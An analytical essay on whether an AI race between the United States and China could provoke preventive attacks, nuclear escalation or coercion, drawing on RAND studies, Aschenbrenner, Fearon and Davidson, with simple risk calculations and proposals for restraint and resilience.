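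Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States and China to communicate and to verify each other's projects. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a critique published in *AI Frontiers*, argues that this is harder than they admit. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND go further in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argue that neither side could pick the moment to attack, because intelligence about the other's progress would be poor and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. They also argue that each side would be close to paranoid about the other, and that MAIM could become a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

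According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty can push leaders toward an attack by feeding their worst fears, or it can persuade them not to take an enormous risk over a danger they can't gauge. The history of preventive attacks offers some support for both. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 on ambiguous evidence, but Iraq was weak. No government has taken a comparable risk against a nuclear-armed great power on evidence that poor.

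In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays produced with RAND, the political scientist Sarah Kreps says she thinks governments are most likely to miscalculate during the ambiguous period before AGI, and that getting through it faster could make the world more stable. That works only if the state that lost the race can accept the result. A government that was certain its rival was about to dominate it would have more reason to attack than one that was still unsure.

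### Whether an attack would work

When Israel bombed Osirak in 1981, it had one reactor to hit. An attack on American or Chinese AI would have to reach hundreds of sites, and Mazarr says neither country could hit that many in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The attack would also leave the engineers alive and the published research available. The model is a file its owner can copy to a safe place before an attack.

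Covert sabotage is cheaper but usually buys only time. Around 2009 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, broke roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Iran replaced them and later enriched far more uranium than before. A corrupted training run would delay a company by some months and waste a lot of its money, and its engineers would then look for the cause.

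But a delay matters more in AI than it did at Natanz, because the race may be close. An attack that delayed American companies by eight months would erase a seven-month lead. Katzke and Futerman therefore imagine an attacker who wants only to erase the lead. However, a state that is close behind has the least reason to attack, since it may catch up anyway. Its motive is strongest when the leader is far ahead, and a delay of a few months would then no longer change who wins.

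In March 2026, after the United States and Israel had begun their second campaign against Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. Customers across the region lost service. The attacks show that data centres, which are large and easy to find, are hard to defend against cheap drones. They are much weaker evidence about preventive war, because Iran was already under attack and was firing at many targets in Gulf states that hosted American forces. The damage did not visibly slow the training of leading American models, most of which happens elsewhere.

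### The risk of nuclear war

An all-out war between the United States and China could kill more people than any previous war, so the case for attacking depends on keeping the attack small. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a state might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even a few small nuclear weapons, and hope that the victim would not dare to escalate. They think having a non-nuclear option makes an attack more likely because that option looks safer.

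A rough calculation shows how much safety the attacker would need. Let *q* be the chance that the rival's project, left alone, ends with the attacker's country subjugated. Let *s* be the chance that an attack stops the project for good, and *e* the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war. Suppose the attacker considers nuclear war and subjugation equally bad. Without an attack, the chance of disaster is *q*. With one, it is *e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*)*q*. The attack lowers the chance of disaster only if

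e < qs/(1 − q + qs)

If the chance of a decisive strategic advantage is 50 per cent, as Delaney estimates, and there is an even chance that the United States would use it to subjugate others, then *q* is 0.25. An attack with a 30 per cent chance of success would then make sense if it carried less than about a 9 per cent risk of nuclear war. If the chance of a decisive advantage is instead 10 per cent, the upper limit given by Delaney's critic, *q* is 0.05 and the risk must be below about 1.6 per cent. A government that thought nuclear war worse than subjugation would accept even less risk.

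Bombing data centres in Virginia would probably be much riskier for a state falling behind in AI than a cyberattack that nobody could trace. Such a state would therefore probably sabotage its rival long before bombing it, and might do so repeatedly because the risk of each act would look tolerable. The danger is that the victim would misread one act of sabotage as the start of a larger attack.

Leaders have sometimes accepted higher risks. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either superpower would go to war over what looks like harmless computing, but they point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than let the Soviet Union gain an advantage. President Kennedy later put the chance that the Soviet Union would have gone to war at between one in three and one in two, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara,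 thought the missiles barely changed the military balance. However, the missiles were visible in photographs, and Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strikes his generals wanted.

Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that the side with better AI might become able to find and destroy the other's nuclear forces. In a crisis over something else, a government that merely suspected its rival could do this might launch its weapons early, even if it had not decided to start a preventive war.

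### What leaders believe

RAND researchers have studied the preventive motive in most detail. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) identified the variables that strengthen or weaken this motive, applied them to three scenarios, and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also thought a state was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from getting one. They based these judgements on reasoning about scenarios because there are no past cases to count.

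In the same work, the risk of attack depends heavily on what leaders believe. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 430* that the risk is highest if they expect AGI to produce explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that people who think powerful AI is coming want to warn governments, but a government that believes the warning has more reason to attack. He wrote that keeping leaders uninformed sounds crazy but isn't easy to rule out.

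*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants advised a simulated US national security adviser during a crisis over advanced AI. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage urged a more aggressive response. The participants were advising the American side and risked nothing, so the exercise is weak evidence of how Beijing would act. But it suggests that two officials with the same intelligence reports could recommend very different responses because they disagree about the technology.

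The beliefs that would justify an attack don't seem common in China now. Mazarr says most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues find little sign, at least in public, that China is racing to superintelligence, and note that the United States has loosened some chip controls, for example by allowing certain sales of Nvidia's H200. They warn that talk of a race could still provoke one. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wants democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese planner who took such statements literally would arrive at a higher *q* than the reports suggest.

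These beliefs could change quickly. AI has advanced fast enough since mid-2026 to surprise specialists, and Chinese officials can follow that progress in the news.

### Taiwan

A state could slow American AI without attacking America by disrupting chip production in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Beijing claims the island as its own. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

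Taiwan differs from Virginia on almost every input. It has few targets, and their locations are public. An attack there would be less likely than one on American soil to bring American nuclear retaliation, although it could easily lead to a war with the United States. Export controls have also reduced what China would lose, since the best Taiwanese chips are the hardest for it to buy.

Bombing Taiwan's chip factories would slow American AI only gradually, however. Chips already installed in American data centres would keep running, and the country's computing power would grow more slowly over the following years. TSMC, which makes most advanced chips, also produces some in Arizona. A Chinese government that feared a decisive American advantage within a year would gain little from the attack, because the lost production would only matter in three years. China would also suffer, because its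 own industries use large numbers of less advanced Taiwanese chips.

If China attacked Taiwan, it would be hard to say how much AI had to do with it, because the Communist Party has wanted the island since 1949. The best evidence would be private statements made before the decision, like those Moltke left in 1914, and historians might wait decades for them.

### Promising restraint

If a state falling behind fears what the leading state would do with its AI, the leading state could try to promise not to do it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would never use AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They see two difficulties. First, a penalty severe enough to hold a country to its promise today could look trivial once AI has made that country vastly more powerful. Second, the people in charge may be replaced,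 or may change their minds as domination comes within reach.

The usual ways of making a promise believable work badly here. A state can spend money to show that it is sincere, but an aggressive state would spend just as much, because it has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack while it builds the technology. A public promise puts the government's reputation at stake, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if breaking it worked. Other governments can punish a state for lying only while they have some power over it.

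Patell and Guest think a deposit is more promising. The United States could place something valuable with a third party and lose it if it attacked. They suggest putting a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. The deposit has to be big enough to matter to a country that AI has made far richer. The United States might also take the chips back by force, but it would then have to fight the host and the country it was attacking at the same time. They consider such a scheme far outside what Washington would accept today.

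Another approach is to build AI that refuses to help violate other countries' sovereignty. A developer could write this into the document that sets out how its model should behave. But nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably, and a rival would have to confirm both that the models it knows about refuse and that no secret model exists. Both are very hard to check, and the second would mean tracking most of the computing power in the United States. Even an AI that refused to design weapons might invent a material or sensor that someone else turned into a weapon, or help build a successor that didn't refuse.

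More modest steps are available now. Congress could demand a say before the United States strikes first. The wording would matter, since a bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. Similar wording might miss an attack by AI-designed weapons, which might involve no soldiers and end within hours. New Pentagon rules for secret weapons derived from AI could backfire, because rivals might conclude that such weapons were coming.

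Patell and Guest admit that these measures would probably fail against a rival that was certain the United States would gain an advantage and abuse it. They expect real rivals to be unsure of both. In the calculation above, if Chinese leaders halved their estimate of the chance that the United States would use its advantage against them, *q* would fall from 0.25 to 0.125, and the risk of nuclear war that they would accept would fall from about 9 per cent to about 4. A promise that a rival only half believes could therefore still prevent an attack. The promise might not have to last for ever if the rival expects to catch up.

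Katzke and Futerman would rather stop the race itself. They think each state would prefer that nobody raced, because racing risks war and losing control of the AI, and that each races only because it fears the other will. On this view, the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They think inspections could give each state the assurance it lacks, and that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI. The present industry gives reason to doubt this, because companies use the same data centres and much the same methods for products and for their most advanced research.

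### Making an attack pointless

A leader can also make itself harder to attack. Mazarr wants the United States and China to pledge not to attack each other's AI programmes, but he concedes that they trust each other too little for the pledge to be enough. His plan relies mainly on resilience. The United States would spread out its data centres, hide some, harden and defend others, and keep spare capacity, so that no single strike could cripple its AI. It would also strengthen its power grids, cybersecurity and disaster services. He argues that peace lasted in the Cold War because each side's weapons could survive a first strike, whereas MAIM requires data centres to stay exposed to one.

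Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, propose something similar in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They would protect the AI industry, develop defences against whatever weapons a rival's AI might produce, and put avoiding disaster ahead of reaching AGI first. This has a practical advantage over promises because it doesn't depend on the other side's trust. In the calculation, resilience lowers *s*, the chance that an attack succeeds. If better protection cut *s* from 30 to 10 per cent, the risk of nuclear war that an attacker would accept would fall from about 9 per cent to about 3.

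Hendrycks and colleagues object that burying data centres would be slow and expensive and would make the situation less stable. A rival that saw a fortified data centre being built would know that it had to attack before construction finished. Protection would also remove the rival's only response if the leader turned aggressive, so China might fear American AI more if it could no longer sabotage it. The objection is weaker if both countries protect themselves at about the same pace, and if AI progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects. In a sudden race, the leader would probably not finish building in time.

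Resilience also makes restraint harder to verify. Inspectors would need to know where the computing power is to rule out a secret American project, and Mazarr's plan would hide some of that computing power.

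## Whether a state ahead in AI would attack or coerce

A state that leads in AI has less reason to fight if its lead is growing, because it can win any war more easily next year. In the meantime, it can buy most of what it needs by selling AI services abroad. Force makes sense only for something the state can't buy and would lose the chance to get by waiting. For example, it might use force to remove a rival's power to threaten it, to stop a rival from getting the same technology, or to take a resource before someone else does.

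### Aschenbrenner's military argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would give its owner complete dominance over states without it. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

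Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress a year, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of progress, about as much as the coalition's lead. The seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones would equal about six years. He thinks a lead of months could still be decisive if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in that time, because hacking alone might then shut down a rival's forces.

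The leader would also have to build the weapons. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories that multiply quickly, growth of tens of per cent a year, millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Forethought's Tom Davidson has estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI, though he now finds faster doubling more plausible than he did then. The United States makes roughly 600 of its most advanced Patriot interceptors a year. If output doubled every year, it would take nearly eleven years to reach a million a year. Converting car factories would save some of that time, and drone production starts from a much larger base, since Ukraine alone makes millions a year.

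All of this is conjecture, as Aschenbrenner partly concedes when he says nobody knows the limits of science. The Gulf War is evidence that a technological lead can let a state win with few losses, but we can learn little from it about when a state with such a lead would attack. The coalition fought because Iraq had seized Kuwait, and it stopped without trying to take Baghdad.

### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect a rival

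Patell and Guest use a definition of decisive strategic advantage that requires the leader to be able to keep its position indefinitely, not just win battles. They doubt AI would make this possible, because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could bear.

Aschenbrenner thinks a state ahead in AI could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent. In his scenario, better sensors would find submarines, mouse-sized drones would sabotage missiles, and factories would build thousands of interceptors for each of the rival's missiles.

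Fearon disagrees in his chapter of the Perry World House collection. The state ahead in AI would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. In either case, thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right the first time, and nobody could rehearse the operation at full scale.

If a rival has 100 separately hidden weapons and a first strike has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 37 per cent. Even if missile defences then stopped nine out of ten of the survivors, the chance that at least one weapon got through would be almost one in ten. These figures assume that successes and failures are independent. A cyberattack that disabled the rival's whole command system could be much more effective, but Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the leading state would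 have to destroy the weapons before the rival recovered.

The rival could also make the job harder, often without advanced AI of its own. It could build decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or choose its movements at random, so that no intelligence, however great, could predict them. If AI made the oceans transparent, it could keep missile submarines in a large lake, beyond the reach of enemy navies. If missile defence became nearly perfect, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's country in advance. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked bomber bases deep inside Russia with drones it had smuggled into the country.

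The weakest part of Fearon's case is timing. These measures take years, and a state whose AI improved very suddenly might strike before its rival had finished them. Fearon also admits he has no answer to an AI that could control people's minds, though he considers that fanciful. But he doesn't need to show that retaliation would be certain, because a state that hopes to gain territory or trade has little reason to accept even a one in ten chance of losing a city.

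Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid the stronger one. A state ahead in AI might therefore get its way over a minor island or a trade rule, but it would struggle to force a nuclear-armed rival to give up its independence. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has defied American pressure for decades despite its tiny economy. It is an imperfect example, because North Korea is also allied with China, can shell Seoul with ordinary artillery, and survived for half a century before it tested a nuclear weapon.

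### How long a lead would last

Even a real advantage may be brief. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted about four years. Soviet spies helped shorten it, and AI should be easier to steal than a bomb, since a trained model is a file. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy research group IAPS, judges that American companies probably can't stop China from tracking their technical progress. Aschenbrenner also warned in 2024 that China could easily steal the key methods, and perhaps the finished models, unless the companies tightened their security. His account therefore supports a long American lead only if that security improves a great deal.

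A rival that steals a leading state's AI methods still needs time to build military power with them, so the leader could stay ahead for a while if it has more chips and factories. But a state that expects its lead to shrink has a reason to use it soon. Frelinger and Mueller warn that a race is dangerous when both sides expect the winner's advantage to be overwhelming and lasting. Once one side is ahead, the danger could be even greater if it believes its advantage is overwhelming but brief, because it could lose the chance to use that advantage by waiting.

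### Attacking to keep a monopoly

A leading state might also attack to keep its monopoly on AGI, which Burdette and Demelash rated as more likely than an attack to prevent such a monopoly. This would be a preventive war, but the attacker would be the stronger side, and its economy might be growing faster than any other. It would fear losing an exceptional advantage rather than falling behind. Unlike an opportunistic conqueror, it might not want its rival's land or wealth, and it might leave the rival alone if the rival never built AGI.

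Powell's model helps explain the rating. Suppose that a state with a monopoly on AGI would win a war against its rival nine times out of ten, but only six times out of ten once the rival had AGI too. With a discount factor of 0.97, the monopolist would rather attack than share the technology if the two sides' combined losses from war were less than about 9.6 years' worth of the stake. Now suppose that nobody has AGI yet, and that the rival would win four times out of ten today but only one time out of ten once the other side had its monopoly. The rival would attack if the combined losses were less than about 9.1 years' worth.

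The shift in power thus gives the two states almost the same motive, but the monopolist can fight with weapons its rival lacks, so it should suffer less damage and have a better chance of stopping the other programme. According to Clark's summary, the cost and effectiveness of an attack are two of the study's four main variables. The monopolist also already has AGI and can see what it does, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to guess what AGI will do.

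A state that developed AGI first would have the strongest motive for war if its lead were long enough to use but visibly closing. If AGI spread within weeks, the monopoly would end before the government could plan a war to protect it, and if rivals were decades behind, there would be no urgency.

States ahead in nuclear weapons have sometimes attacked a rival's nuclear programme and sometimes held back. Israel, which most analysts believe has had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, is the only country in the Middle East that has them. It bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981, another in Syria in 2007, and Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons. American officials discussed destroying China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964 but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. Israel's targets were much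 weaker than the Soviet Union or China, and none could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state ahead in AI would find China far harder to attack today than it was in 1964, because China now has hundreds of nuclear warheads.

A state ahead in AI is more likely to protect its monopoly by coercing rivals than by attacking them. Aschenbrenner wants an alliance of democracies to use its lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else. He models this on the nuclear non-proliferation system, in which countries that gave up the bomb got help with peaceful nuclear power, and American military strength backed the bargain. A government could sincerely believe it was preventing a catastrophe while keeping a rival permanently weaker. The rival would have trouble telling whether the aim was safety or dominance, and might resist for that reason.

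### What a leader would want from weaker countries

Industrial states mostly conquered countries that were far behind them, and nuclear deterrence protects few such countries now. Root's game-theory models of the AI race concern rival great powers, so they can't show how the winner would treat other countries.

A state leading in AI would need copper, rare earths, electricity, sites for data centres, and advanced chips, all of which it can buy. OpenAI and its partners agreed in 2025 to build a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi, where energy is plentiful. Davidson's example of American AI systems working with German factories suggests how profitable such trade could be. A conqueror would gain especially little from seizing chip plants, because they depend on engineers who may flee and on a constant supply of foreign parts and chemicals.

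Fast growth also changes what a territory is worth. In the earlier example of colonial conquest, a territory with an income of 8 a year was worth 160 at 5 per cent interest and cost 100 to take. If investment at home returned 30 per cent a year, the same income would be worth only 27, and the state would do better to build factories. But if the boom made the territory's minerals scarcer and the income from them grew by 25 per cent a year, the territory would again be worth 160. Conquest would be most tempting where a mineral was essential and hard to replace, and where the owner refused to sell it or might sell it to a rival.

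Weak countries today have some protections that African states lacked in 1880. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory. The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids states to use force against one another's territory, and few recognised states have disappeared through conquest since. That protection has weakened. Russia has annexed parts of Ukraine, and in January 2025 Donald Trump, then president-elect, refused to rule out using force to obtain Greenland, which has large deposits of rare earths.

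Conquerors also face armed resistance more often than they used to, but AI could make that resistance less effective. Aschenbrenner describes robot police and mass surveillance that would let a dictator control his own people without relying on soldiers who might disobey. The same tools could police an occupied country without the troop casualties that can turn voters at home against an occupation. No state has yet tried anything like this on the scale of a whole country.

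Fearon thinks the first armies to exploit AI may be able to take land from countries without nuclear weapons, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh from Armenian forces. But he guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, since attackers have to cross open ground under increasingly accurate fire. This advantage helps a weak state only if someone will sell it the weapons. Ethiopia defeated Italy in 1896 with rifles and artillery bought from Europeans, and a state leading in AI could prevent a similar victory by keeping its best military AI to itself.

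### Withholding AI, and Carvalho's comparison with colonialism

A state ahead in AI might be able to coerce others without using soldiers. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, compares cutting off a country's access to AI to a strike by its workforce. If a country's firms had replaced staff with American AI, the United States could stop much of their work by cutting off access. It could also make other countries depend on it for defence against new weapons. Carvalho expects poor countries to have very little bargaining power apart from their control of resources such as rare minerals. Britain's treaty ports in China are a loose precedent, although Britain had to fight a war to get them.

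This leverage depends on AI having few suppliers. Carvalho wrote just after DeepSeek released its R1 model, and he accepted that if powerful AI became cheap to build and run, any country could have its own and the threat would disappear. The models that anyone can download are only a short way behind the best closed ones, which makes that outcome more likely. A country that downloaded such a model could keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing did. But the country would still need chips to run the model, and the United States already restricts chip exports.

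Carvalho considers an extreme scenario in which AI makes most people economically useless, inside the leading country as well as outside it. He says the closest precedent may be what colonial rule did to indigenous societies, but his comparison is about the loss of skills and ways of life, not about whether a leading state would attack or coerce others. Colonial governments took land and children and suppressed religious and economic practices. Communities lost the skills and role models that had sustained them, and many people could neither return to the old way of life nor succeed in the new one. In his scenario, AI has a similar effect because students stop learning skills that machines already have, which leaves fewer skilled people for the next generation to learn from.

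The comparison suggests one way a society could decline without losing a war. But colonial governments used force, and much of the damage came from the force itself, while students who stop learning to code do so by choice. Carvalho calls his scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome, and doesn't estimate its probability. The scenario also doesn't fit easily with a large growth gap in the leader's favour, because he thinks output might shrink in the leading country too.

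### Claiming resources in space

Davidson describes how a country could become dominant without taking anything from anyone on Earth. If it were temporarily far ahead in technology, it could build solar collectors and factories across the solar system. Because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, it could end up with over 99.9 per cent of all the resources in use. Even if other countries later copied its inventions, it would still hold the energy and materials it had already claimed.

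How much this would change depends on whether a country with an early lead could claim nearly all the new resources. If a country with 60 per cent of world output could claim only 60 per cent of them, its share would stay the same. Expanding into space would then make its lead permanent but not larger. Davidson doesn't know which is more likely. One small piece of evidence that a leader could take a disproportionate share is that a single American company, SpaceX, operates more than half of all active satellites because its rockets are so much cheaper. But operating satellites near Earth is very different from building factories around the sun, and nobody has yet mined anything in space for profit.

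States have reason to move quickly into unclaimed space, because another state may take it first, whereas they have reason to wait if a territory on Earth becomes easier to conquer every year. Competition created the same urgency in Africa in the 1880s, although Africa, unlike space, was inhabited. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space. It is less clear about resources, and an American law of 2015 lets companies own what they extract.

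A country that left the others behind in this way might still provoke a war. Davidson notes that rivals might foresee the leader becoming strong enough to dominate them, and suggests that the leader could promise to respect their sovereignty. The rivals would have to trust that promise for as long as the leader held the solar system. If they didn't, their best chance to stop the leader would come early, while its rockets still had to launch from Earth.
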